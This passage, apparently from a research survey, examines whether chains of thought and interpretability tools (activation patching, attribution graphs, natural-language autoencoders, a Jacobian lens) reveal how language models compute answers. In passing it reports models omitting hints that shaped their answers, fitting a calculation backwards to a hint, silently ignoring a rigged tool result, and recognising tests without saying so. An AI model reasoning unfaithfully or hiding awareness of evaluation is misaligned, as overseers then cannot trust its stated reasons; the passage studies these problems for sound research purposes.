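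A language model is in a similar position, since each step starts from only the text so far. Models store some activations between steps to save time, but they could recompute them all from the text. So the text is the only thing that carries information forward, which computer scientists call the state of a computation.

Levy and colleagues use the Catalan numbers to show why a state isn't an explanation. The sequence begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and a program can calculate each number from the earlier ones:

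$$C_n=\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}C_iC_{n-1-i}.$$

The program needs 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 to calculate 42, but nobody could be certain of the formula from those numbers alone. A different program might calculate two numbers at a time and write down only the second. Another might add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 when it reads them back, so its notes would begin 11, 11, 12, 15. A reader who took these notes literally would misunderstand them, even though the program would work correctly.

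This is a strong argument against treating a chain as evidence for a process claim merely because the model needed it. It is weaker as a description of actual language models, because the program that adds 10 shows only that written steps could mean something different to the model, not that they usually do. Researchers can test for such a hidden meaning by rewording a chain while preserving its ordinary meaning, since a private code that depended on the choice of words would probably stop working.

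The Catalan example also shows that a state can support a claim about influence. Changing the written 14 to 15 makes the next number 44 instead of 42, so the 14 influenced the result. Someone can establish this without knowing the formula.

### Hints that act through the steps

Zaman and Srivastava accept that models often fail to mention hints, but argue that the hint experiment shows their chains of thought to be incomplete, not unfaithful. They reason that any short text about a large parallel computation must omit some of it, and that a chain can reflect the reasons that decided an answer without naming the cue that prompted them.

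Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual result. Across three small models, three sets of questions and three kinds of hint, at least 80 per cent of the chains of thought counted as unfaithful because they didn't mention the hint. They then applied other tests to the same chains.

One test replaced the whole chain with three dots. If the model then abandoned the hinted answer, the chain had contributed to it. This happened in more than 20 per cent of cases in many of the settings, and in 60 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B when black squares marked the hinted option. Another test retrained the model to unlearn a single step and checked whether its answer without a chain changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains contained a step that passed. (This test works only where the model gives the same answer with and without a chain.)

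They also sampled 128 answers per question and estimated the probability that at least one of $k$ chains would mention the hint. If $c$ of the $n$ chains that followed the hint mention it, the estimate for one question is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Gemma 3 4B's score for the professor hint reached almost 0.9 with 16 attempts. The small models' scores hardly rose for hints in metadata or black squares. Zaman and Srivastava infer that chains of thought often omit the professor for lack of space, since a truly unfaithful model wouldn't mention him no matter how many attempts it had.

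This inference is weak. If a chain has any chance of mentioning a hint, more attempts make at least one mention more likely. A model that mentions the professor in a random 13 per cent of its chains would reach 0.89 after 16 attempts. Scores for the other hints would stay flat if the model mentioned them extremely rarely. And a user who reads only one chain doesn't benefit from the other 15, which might have been more complete.

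Their better argument comes from mediation analysis, which divides an effect into a part that acts directly and a part that acts through an intermediate step. Let $x$ be the original prompt and $c$ the chain the model writes for it. Let $x_h$ be the prompt with the hint and $c_h$ the chain that follows from it, which doesn't mention the hint. If $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer, the two effects are

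$$\text{direct}=\mathbb E\big[p_h(x_h,c)-p_h(x,c)\big],\qquad \text{indirect}=\mathbb E\big[p_h(x,c_h)-p_h(x,c)\big].$$

To measure the direct effect, one adds the hint to the prompt but keeps the original chain. To measure the indirect effect, one removes the hint but keeps the chain it produced. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with the original prompt and chain. If adding only the hint raises it to 0.30, the direct effect is 0.20. If swapping only the chain raises it to 0.45, the indirect effect is 0.35. In the second case, the new chain raises the answer's probability even though neither the prompt nor the chain mentions the professor in the hint.

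With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect when metadata revealed the answer, but generally smaller with the black squares. Among the larger models, Llama-3.3-70B also showed indirect effects, but the metadata hint had a negative indirect effect on Qwen-3-32B. The chains of thought produced with that hint made the hinted answer *less* likely, so they can't have moved the model towards it.

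The mediation results refute the claim that an unmentioned hint always bypasses the written steps, but they don't show that the steps are honest reasons. If a model reads that a professor favours C and writes a one-sided argument for C, that argument will make C more likely even after someone removes the hint from the prompt. A rationalisation can therefore have a large indirect effect too. Zaman and Srivastava have shown that such text helps to produce the answer, so it isn't only a rationalisation after the fact.

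In Barez and colleagues' terms, these chains can satisfy causal relevance but fail completeness. In the 2026 version of their paper, they concede that hint experiments may overstate unfaithfulness, and Zaman and Srivastava say they don't consider all chains faithful. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from Lyu's and Mayne's definitions, which differ on whether an account that omits a deciding factor is unfaithful or merely incomplete. Under either definition, a chain that doesn't mention the professor isn't evidence that he didn't influence the answer.

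### Evidence that could settle the dispute

More hint experiments of the same kind won't resolve the disagreement, because both sides expect chains to omit hints. Their empirical disagreement is about whether the steps that do appear describe what the model relied on.

Two recent studies look for undisclosed influences without planting any. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) compares the support that a chain of reasoning gives for each step with what the model's predictions depend on. For instance, if step 4 follows logically from steps 2 and 3, but removing step 1 also changes the probability the model assigns to step 4, then the model is using step 1 even though the argument doesn't present it as support. The share of such hidden dependence was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was correct, so a right answer is poor evidence that the reasoning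 is faithful. The method requires someone to judge which steps support which.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, use a second network to break a model's activations into features that they treat as concepts. They then find the features that are active both when the model answers directly and when it answers after a chain of thought. Removing these shared features when the model answered directly lowered the answer's probability far more than removing random ones. Some of the important features corresponded to nothing in the written chain. This is evidence that the chain can omit concepts that influence the answer, and it doesn't depend on a planted hint, but it comes only from cases where the chain left the answer unchanged.

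Combining a hint with Pan and Pan's edits would address the dispute more directly. A researcher could add a misleading hint to an arithmetic problem, select the chains that lead to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and change a number in each. If the answers change to the values that the edited steps imply, the written calculation determined the answers, as Zaman and Srivastava would expect. If the answers stay at the hinted value, the model was following the hint rather than the written calculation.

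## The view that an explanation must describe the internal computation

Editing a written calculation can show that a model used it, but the network still has to compute each token of that calculation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, hold that a process claim is a claim about those internal steps. They can test the claim by finding the steps in the network's activations, changing one, and checking whether the output changes as the claimed procedure predicts. Outputs alone can't establish the claim, as the sorting algorithms showed. Neither can the model's own account, because a model can learn from its training text how people describe a task without having access to how it does the task itself. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compares this with people not knowing all the details of how their own brains work.

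### Changing a step inside the network

The basic technique is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the same sentence about Oakland with "Sacramento". A researcher runs the Oakland sentence and saves the activations at one layer and position. She then runs the Dallas sentence, overwrites the activations at that layer and position with the saved ones, and lets the later layers continue. If $D$ is the log-probability of "Sacramento" minus that of "Austin", the effect of the patch is

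$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{Dallas}}}{D_{\text{Oakland}}-D_{\text{Dallas}}}.$$

If $D$ is −4 for Dallas, 4 for Oakland and 2 after the patch, the effect is 0.75, which means the patch moved $D$ three quarters of the way from its Dallas value to its Oakland value.

Repeating this at every layer and position shows where the model carries the information that distinguishes the two sentences, but not what that information is. The saved activations might represent the city Oakland, the state California, or the answer "Sacramento", and any of the three would change the answer in the same way. To find out, the researcher can patch the activations into a sentence that asks for the state's largest city. A representation of California should produce "Los Angeles", while a representation of the answer "Sacramento" should not.

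Causal abstraction turns this reasoning into a definition of explanation. A simple algorithm explains a network if matching interventions on both give matching outputs. Suppose a network adds three numbers, starting with either the first two or the last two. Both procedures give the same output for every input, but an intervention can distinguish them. A researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 9), then copies the activations that she suspects of holding the subtotal from the second run into the first. If they hold the sum of the first two numbers, the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. If they hold the sum of the last two, it becomes 1 + 14 = 15. If the output is still 6, those activations probably don't hold either subtotal.

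In general, let $h$ be the activations that correspond to the variable $S$ in the algorithm $A$. The algorithm explains the network $N$ if

$$N_{h\leftarrow h(s)}(b)=A_{S\leftarrow S(s)}(b)$$

for every pair of inputs $b$ and $s$. The left side is the network's output for $b$ after someone overwrites $h$ with its value for $s$, and the right side is the algorithm's output after the same swap. In practice researchers test a sample of pairs and report how often the two sides agree. Even perfect agreement leaves a difficulty, since several internal accounts can pass the same test.

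### Replacing parts of the network with readable features

These tests require a guess about which activations represent "Texas" or "subtotal". Individual neurons are a poor basis for that guess because most respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, addressed this problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. They trained a second network to imitate Haiku's feed-forward blocks using 30 million features, few of which are active at once. People can label many of these features by reading the texts that activate them.

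Because the imitation is imperfect, the researchers add "error nodes" for each prompt, which contain the difference between the original activations and the imitated ones. They also copy the attention weights from the original run. Then they calculate how strongly the active features affect each other and the output, remove the weak connections and group related features by hand. The result is a graph of the steps from prompt to answer.

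The graph for the Dallas sentence contained a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. It also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used two-step reasoning and a shortcut in parallel. Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers checked it against the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from the Oakland sentence, the model answered "Sacramento".

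In a medical example, the prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, severe pain in the upper right abdomen and mildly raised liver enzymes, and asked for the one other symptom to check. The model answered "visual disturbances", a warning sign of the pregnancy complication preeclampsia. The prompt didn't contain the word "preeclampsia", but features for it were active, mostly because of the pregnancy and the blood pressure. Suppressing these features changed the most likely answer to decreased appetite, a symptom of gallbladder and bile duct disorders, which were the alternative diagnosis in the graph. This is good evidence that a representation of preeclampsia helped produce the answer.

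The method worked less well for a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model suggested asking about chest pain, but the graph showed only weak connections from his symptoms to the features for acute coronary syndrome. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model was comparing diagnoses at all.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that even the published successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Nobody can interpret the graphs' error nodes, which represent the part of the computation that the learned features fail to reproduce. The graphs also copy their attention weights from the original model, so they can show what information moved between positions but not why the model attended to those positions.

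The interventions used for confirmation also have limits. The researchers hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer. This guarantees that direct effects before that layer match the graph, so they treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. Some outputs changed only when the intervention was much stronger than the features' normal activity, as in an experiment on how the model recognises unfamiliar names. Such a result shows what a feature can do at that strength, which may differ from what it did in the original run.

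### Adding 36 and 59

In the study's best-known result, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95, and the graph showed two parallel paths to the answer. One path estimated the rough size of the sum, while the other computed its last digit, using features that respond to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, and that favour a result ending in 5. Together these are enough, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, the sum must be 95.

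When asked how it got the answer, the model gave the method taught in school: it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This explanation doesn't describe the paths in the graph, although it is plausible and arithmetically correct, and someone could use it to predict the model's answers to similar sums.

The last-digit features were also active in other contexts, including a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. The correct year was 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the features for 6 and 9 with those for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected if those features determine the last digit, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

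That is strong evidence for the last-digit path. The evidence that the model did *not* carry the 1 is weaker, because a graph with error nodes may leave out a path. We can conclude that the school method was not the whole process, but something resembling a carry may still have taken place somewhere in the network.

Barez and colleagues' trigonometry example also comes from this study. The solution required multiplying a cosine by 5, and the model worked backwards from a hint that the answer was 4. In the graph, the hinted 4 and the factor of 5 led to 0.8, which the model then presented as the cosine it had calculated. A hint experiment could have shown that the hint changed the answer, but not that the model had chosen the cosine to fit the hint.

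### Objects inside an unfinished image

Researchers have also changed representations inside diffusion models. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) trained simple linear models, called probes, to predict properties of a scene from the activations of Stable Diffusion. The probes could separate the main object from the background and estimate depth at early denoising steps, when the image still looked like noise to people.

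A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also ran an intervention. They kept the prompt and the starting noise the same but altered the activations so that the probe would locate the object somewhere else. The object in the finished picture moved accordingly. This supports the claim that the generator represents the object's position early and uses that representation to draw it. Maps laid over finished pictures can't support that claim about process on their own. The experiment doesn't show which word of the prompt put the object there.

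### Turning activations into text

Tracing a graph takes a lot of work, and the available features may not include the concept that matters. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, instead trained language models to describe activations in English. Their system has two modules, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser $V$ receives one activation vector $h$ and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor $R$ receives only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training minimises the average error,

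$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2,\qquad z\sim V(\cdot\mid h),$$

and the researchers report the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal L}{\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Nothing in this objective requires the descriptions to be readable. The researchers therefore began by training both modules on summaries of text, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Joint training then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

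In one use of the method, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool to solve an arithmetic problem. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and a separate graph of its features supported this.

The researchers also looked for signs that the model represented a situation as a test without saying so in its text. They read descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response, and counted the response if any description referred to a test. They counted more than 5 per cent of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its text. They also counted 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4 per cent), both of which were about designing evaluations. Rewriting the prompts of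 11 evaluations to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in every case, though some differences were within the noise. The researchers recommend using the rate only for comparisons, because the 50-token rule is arbitrary.

In July 2026 Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, described a method that reads words from activations without a second language model to write them. For each layer $\ell$ they calculate how a small change in the running total $h_\ell$ at one position affects the final layer's total at that position and later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts:

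$$J_\ell=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell)=\operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big),$$

where $t'\ge t$. This "Jacobian lens" ranks the words that an activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Exchanging the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the expected new answer in 54 per cent of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

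Swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer did, which is evidence against the possible objection that the direction for "spider" already contains some of the answer "8". The researchers also swapped France for China in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed to the correct one for China. However, across 16 kinds of question with various subjects, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 at double strength.

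The title refers to a theory in neuroscience that the brain has a limited shared store of information that many specialised processes can use. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the directions found by the lens play a similar role in language models. They split the models' representations of intermediate concepts into a part made up of lens directions and a remainder. Swapping the lens part changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of trials, although that part accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the representation's variance. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent of trials, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers held the relevant lens directions at their original values.

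### Whether the text is faithful

A word can appear in the lens without affecting the task. In one experiment, researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens during both tasks, so the researchers could tell that the first task depended on it only by making the replacement.

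The lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token. Its readings for the first third of the layers are mostly uninterpretable, and its leading directions never account for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations. Removing those directions barely changed the model's performance on tasks such as classifying sentiment and extracting answers from a text. A factor's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that it played no part in an output.

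Natural language autoencoders have a further problem because the verbaliser is a language model and can make things up. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the verbaliser's claims about the general topic of the input were right about 64 per cent of the time, and those about specific details such as quotations only 24 per cent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for recurring themes, because claims that appear at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. But these figures cover claims about the input text, which anyone can check, so they don't show how often the descriptions are right about the model's reasoning.

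Accurate reconstruction isn't enough either, because the two modules could develop a private code, a possibility Levy and colleagues raised for written steps. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French and shuffling their points. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. The verbaliser might still infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain. On average, deleting true claims from a description harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

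A stronger test is to edit the description and use the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the activations. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a carrot, the description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, and added the resulting difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then wrote a line that fitted the new rhyme. Since the edit contained the word "mouse", it may simply have made that word more likely.

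Another experiment avoids this weakness. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, without naming any number. Adding the corresponding change to the activations made odd answers much more common, and had a larger effect than a random change. This supports the claim that the model's representation of the reward influenced its choice. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

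These edits are checks that could refute an explanation, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* calls for, but each edit tests only the statement it changes. A description contains four or five passages, and a successful edit to one doesn't certify the others. That may be acceptable in an audit, because investigators can treat the text as a source of hypotheses. In one test, automated investigators had to discover why a deliberately mistrained model behaved oddly. The Decoder reports that they succeeded 12 per cent of the time with the descriptions and without access to the training data, compared with almost never for the other tools.

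### Detecting unfaithful reasoning

In October 2026, Wang, He and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to classify chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful (*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*). They fed a question and a finished chain to a small model, divided the chain into five stages and applied the lens at each layer. They compared faithful and unfaithful chains for the same questions to find words whose directions were more active in the faithful ones, such as "text", "provided" and "assess". A simple classifier then used the strength of these words, and how it changed across layers and stages, to classify new chains.

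The table shows balanced accuracy averaged over five datasets. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful chains, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens classifier | 0.749 | 0.737 |
| Best alternative method | 0.655 | 0.644 |
| Language model that reads only the text | 0.575 | 0.502 |

The classifier kept 88 to 90 per cent of its accuracy when the researchers trained it on one dataset and applied it to another. It is still wrong about a quarter of the time, so it can flag chains for closer review but can't certify them.

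The method also doesn't match the claim that it verbalises a model's computation. The activations come from the small model as it reads the chain, and in most cases a different model wrote the chain. If GPT-4o-mini used a shortcut and left it out of the text, Qwen's activations can't contain any record of it. They can contain only what Qwen computes from the question and the text, such as signs that the argument has drifted from the question. The results therefore show that unfaithful chains differ in ways that can be detected from another model's activations. To test whether the lens detects the process behind an answer, one would have to apply it to the model that wrote the chain, while it was writing, and compare the accuracy with that of an outside reader.

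## Whether tests can single out one account of the computation

Different accounts of a model's computation can predict the same result from a swap such as "ant" for "spider". How much this weakens a claim about the model's process depends on how many accounts pass the usual tests and how much those accounts differ.

### Two readings of one network

The function XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. This small network computes it for inputs $a$ and $b$:

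$$h_1=\max(0,\,a+b),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,a+b-0.5),\qquad \text{output}=3h_1-4h_2.$$

| Inputs | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

One could read $h_1$ as OR, counting 1 and 2 as true, and $h_2$ as AND, counting only 1.5 as true. The network then computes OR but not AND, which is XOR. But one could instead read $h_1$ as AND, counting only 2 as true, and $h_2$ as OR, counting 0.5 and 1.5 as true. Both readings fit everything the network does on its four possible inputs.

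Swapping a value of $h_1$ from one run into another distinguishes the two readings. Suppose a researcher runs the network with both inputs at 0 but replaces $h_1$ with 2, its value when both inputs are 1. The output becomes 6, which counts as 1 if the threshold is 0.5. If $h_1$ is OR, the swap makes OR true and leaves AND false, so the output should be 1. If $h_1$ is AND, the swap makes AND true and leaves OR false, so the output should be 0. The result therefore refutes the reading of $h_1$ as AND. The reading of $h_1$ as OR gives the right output for all nine combinations of values.

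Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched small networks exhaustively to find how many accounts of the computation pass such tests. One network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tried every way of removing neurons and connections and ran what was left. In 85 cases, the remaining part, called a circuit, still computed XOR perfectly. They found an average of 536 ways per circuit to interpret the neurons as logic gates consistent with their activations.

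Those readings only had to fit the network's normal behaviour, like the two readings of $h_1$. Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for groups of neurons that could hold its intermediate values. In this test, the swaps had to have the effects the algorithm predicted. They tried two formulas for XOR and found 159 ways to place them in the network with perfect agreement, including at least one for each formula.

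As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one placement. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of accounts, but going beyond four gates did not clearly reduce it further.

These totals overstate the disagreement. Two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection. And if a value passes unchanged from one layer to the next, a swap in either layer has the same effect, so one algorithm can be placed in either layer and counted twice. But the two XOR formulas use different intermediate steps, and perfect agreement on swaps gave no reason to prefer either.

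### A recoding that fits any algorithm

A network need not store each value in its own neurons, so researchers often recode a layer's activations with an invertible function $\phi$ before making a swap. They overwrite some of the resulting coordinates, then convert back with $\phi^{-1}$. Distributed alignment search, a common method, trains $\phi$ so that the swaps agree with a proposed algorithm as often as possible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if $\phi$ can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions some $\phi$ gives perfect agreement for any network and any algorithm that solve the same task.

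In the example of adding three numbers, let $A$ be the input (1, 2, 3) and $B$ the input (4, 5, 9). A researcher can choose a $\phi$ with two coordinates that each identify the whole input, so that $A$ becomes $(A, A)$ and $B$ becomes $(B, B)$. If she runs $A$ and overwrites the first coordinate with its value from $B$, she gets $(B, A)$. No input produces this pair, so she can still decide which activations it stands for.

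A researcher who thinks the network adds the first two numbers first can make $\phi^{-1}$ convert $(B, A)$ into activations from which the later layers output 12. A colleague who thinks it adds the last two first can choose activations that lead to 15. Both will find that their account agrees perfectly with the network, because both have built the predicted answer into $\phi$.

The proof generalises this construction. It assumes that all possible inputs can be listed, that every layer keeps different inputs distinct, and that each layer has some activations leading to each possible answer. The network must also solve the task and have enough neurons to hold the algorithm's steps in order. The listed inputs take up only a tiny part of the space of real-valued activations, so there is always room for mixed cases such as $(B, A)$. Real computers store activations with limited precision, so the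 proof describes an idealised network.

The proof also doesn't show that anyone could find such a $\phi$ from data. Sutter and colleagues tested this with language models from the Pythia family, using a neural network as $\phi$. In the task, a sentence mentions two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then describes Kristi giving something to someone. The model should complete the sentence with "Juana". The proposed algorithm identifies the repeated name and outputs the other.

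With a complex $\phi$, swaps agreed with this algorithm 100 per cent of the time in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. In a model with 410 million parameters, agreement was nearly perfect throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The theorem doesn't cover networks that fail the task, so this is a separate experimental result. It suggests that $\phi$ itself had learned to do the task.

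### Pathways the model does not normally use

Even a very simple recoding can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described an illusion that can arise when researchers patch activations along a single direction $v$ of length 1. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations for two prompts, patching from $A$ into $B$ gives

$$h_B^{\text{patched}}=h_B+(v\cdot h_A-v\cdot h_B)\,v.$$

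Suppose the activations have two coordinates. The first differs between the prompts, but the later layers ignore it. The second can change the answer, but it is 0 for both prompts. Let $h_A=(1,0)$, $h_B=(-1,0)$ and $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$. Replacing the component of $h_B$ along $v$ with that of $h_A$ gives $(0,1)$. The second coordinate is now 1, so the answer changes, as though $v$ represented the difference between the prompts. In normal use, neither prompt activates that coordinate.

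Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a real language model on the same name task. It seemed to represent the positions of the names, but it lay in a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task. They argue that a similar effect explains why researchers can edit a fact in a model by changing weights that don't appear to store it.

Researchers who had developed distributed alignment search replied to this finding. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the technical definition of an illusion, and that the illusions found in practice result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also point out that such directions still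 help people predict and control the model.

An engineer who wants to steer a model may need only an explanation that predicts and controls its output. A patient who wants to know how the model reached a negative decision also needs the explanation to describe pathways that were active at the time, because an inactive pathway can't have been part of the process.

The illusion doesn't affect every patch. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction that does represent the names' positions, and confirmed it with further experiments. They consider patches to the running total between layers less prone to the illusion. In the two-coordinate example, patching only the part of $v$ that the later layers can use exposes the illusion. That part is the second coordinate, which is the same for both prompts, so the patch changes nothing.

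### Readable features in untrained networks

Many accounts of a model's computation use features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. To check whether the features are interpretable, researchers have a language model describe each one from texts that activate it, then test whether the description helps identify which words activate the feature.

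*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and to copies with random weights. The scores were similar in many settings, especially for the larger models. So a good score, like the heat maps that barely changed after randomisation, doesn't show that a method has found something the model learned. Scores did fall to near chance in a control where every occurrence of a word received a fresh random vector.

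But features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, while those in the random models mostly responded to one token or a few. A feature for the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe, and it can exist before any training because each token has its own vector. Its description may correctly capture what an untrained network does, but we can infer little from it about learned reasoning.

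Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing features with those from random networks. Their result doesn't refute the account of the preeclampsia answer, because that account rested on interventions as well as readable labels.

### Ways to narrow the choice

The most obvious way to rule out Sutter's construction is to allow only linear recodings. Some evidence supports this restriction, since a linear $\phi$ achieved near-perfect agreement in the 410-million-parameter model only after full training. But Sutter and colleagues could not give a principled reason for it, and they cite evidence that models represent some things non-linearly, such as numbers arranged along a helix. The restriction also would not rule out Makelov's illusion, which requires only one direction, or Méloux's rival accounts, which used groups of neurons without any trained recoding.

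Testing on new inputs is more promising. When Sutter and colleagues trained a complex $\phi$ on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, agreement was low. But their recodings generalised to new sentences with familiar names, so new sentences alone don't make a test demanding. Researchers can also hold back some kinds of intervention until they have settled on an account. The reading of $h_1$ as AND fitted every input but failed when someone tried the right swap.

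Preferring the shortest account helps less. Simplicity did not single out one explanation in Méloux's experiments, and it can't be used to choose between the two readings of $h_1$ and $h_2$, which are equally short. It also seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different explanation because it involves one more neuron. Finally, training may produce a procedure that isn't the simplest, so a short account can be wrong.

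Some researchers would accept several accounts. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Accounts at different levels can both be true. For example, "the model identifies the state and then its capital" is compatible with a list of the attention heads involved. But two accounts that give different steps at the same level conflict, even if both are useful.

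*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats causal abstraction as necessary but not sufficient for a valid account. It also objects that the definition is all-or-nothing, which makes a partly correct account hard to assess. The share of successful swaps measures the degree of agreement, but two incomplete accounts with the same score may fail in different places.

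*Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, asks researchers to state their assumptions. Someone who patches activations may assume, for example, that the chosen components include every relevant pathway and that the patch doesn't activate a dormant one. The paper reports that a well-known study of the name task did not state that its circuit included every causal pathway. Stating an assumption shows other researchers what to test, though it doesn't make the assumption true.

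### When different circuits do the same job

If a search finds two different circuits, the model may have two mechanisms, or the search may have selected different but interchangeable parts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in five Pythia models. The models had to copy a word from earlier in a sequence. For example, after "A B C D", some unrelated words and then "A B C", a model should produce "D". The words came from four frequency bands, from rarer to more common, or from a mixture of all four. An automatic method removed connections that hardly affected the output, producing 75 circuits in total.

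The circuits differed considerably. In the largest model, two circuits for the same band shared an average of 38.5 per cent of their combined connections, while two from different bands shared 36.6 per cent. This gap was small but larger than chance would explain, so one might conclude that the model copies rare and common words differently.

To test that conclusion, the researchers took the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those found in only one. The added connections improved accuracy in the other conditions by 81 to 97 per cent as much as in their own, depending on the model. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most conditions were enough to achieve at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

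A control experiment showed that these methods can detect a real difference. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Disabling components confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts of the network. In this case, the circuits differed in function as well as structure.

Much of the variety among circuits therefore probably comes from redundant connections. This makes Méloux's large counts less worrying for language models, at least on simple tasks. But Bayat Makou and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the circuits "implement the same computation". Circuits that work on each other's inputs may still take different steps, and the study did not test for differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

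The circuits also transferred unevenly between rarer and more common words. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words were 92.1 per cent accurate on more common ones, while circuits for more common words were 71.7 per cent accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits.

### Tests with a known answer

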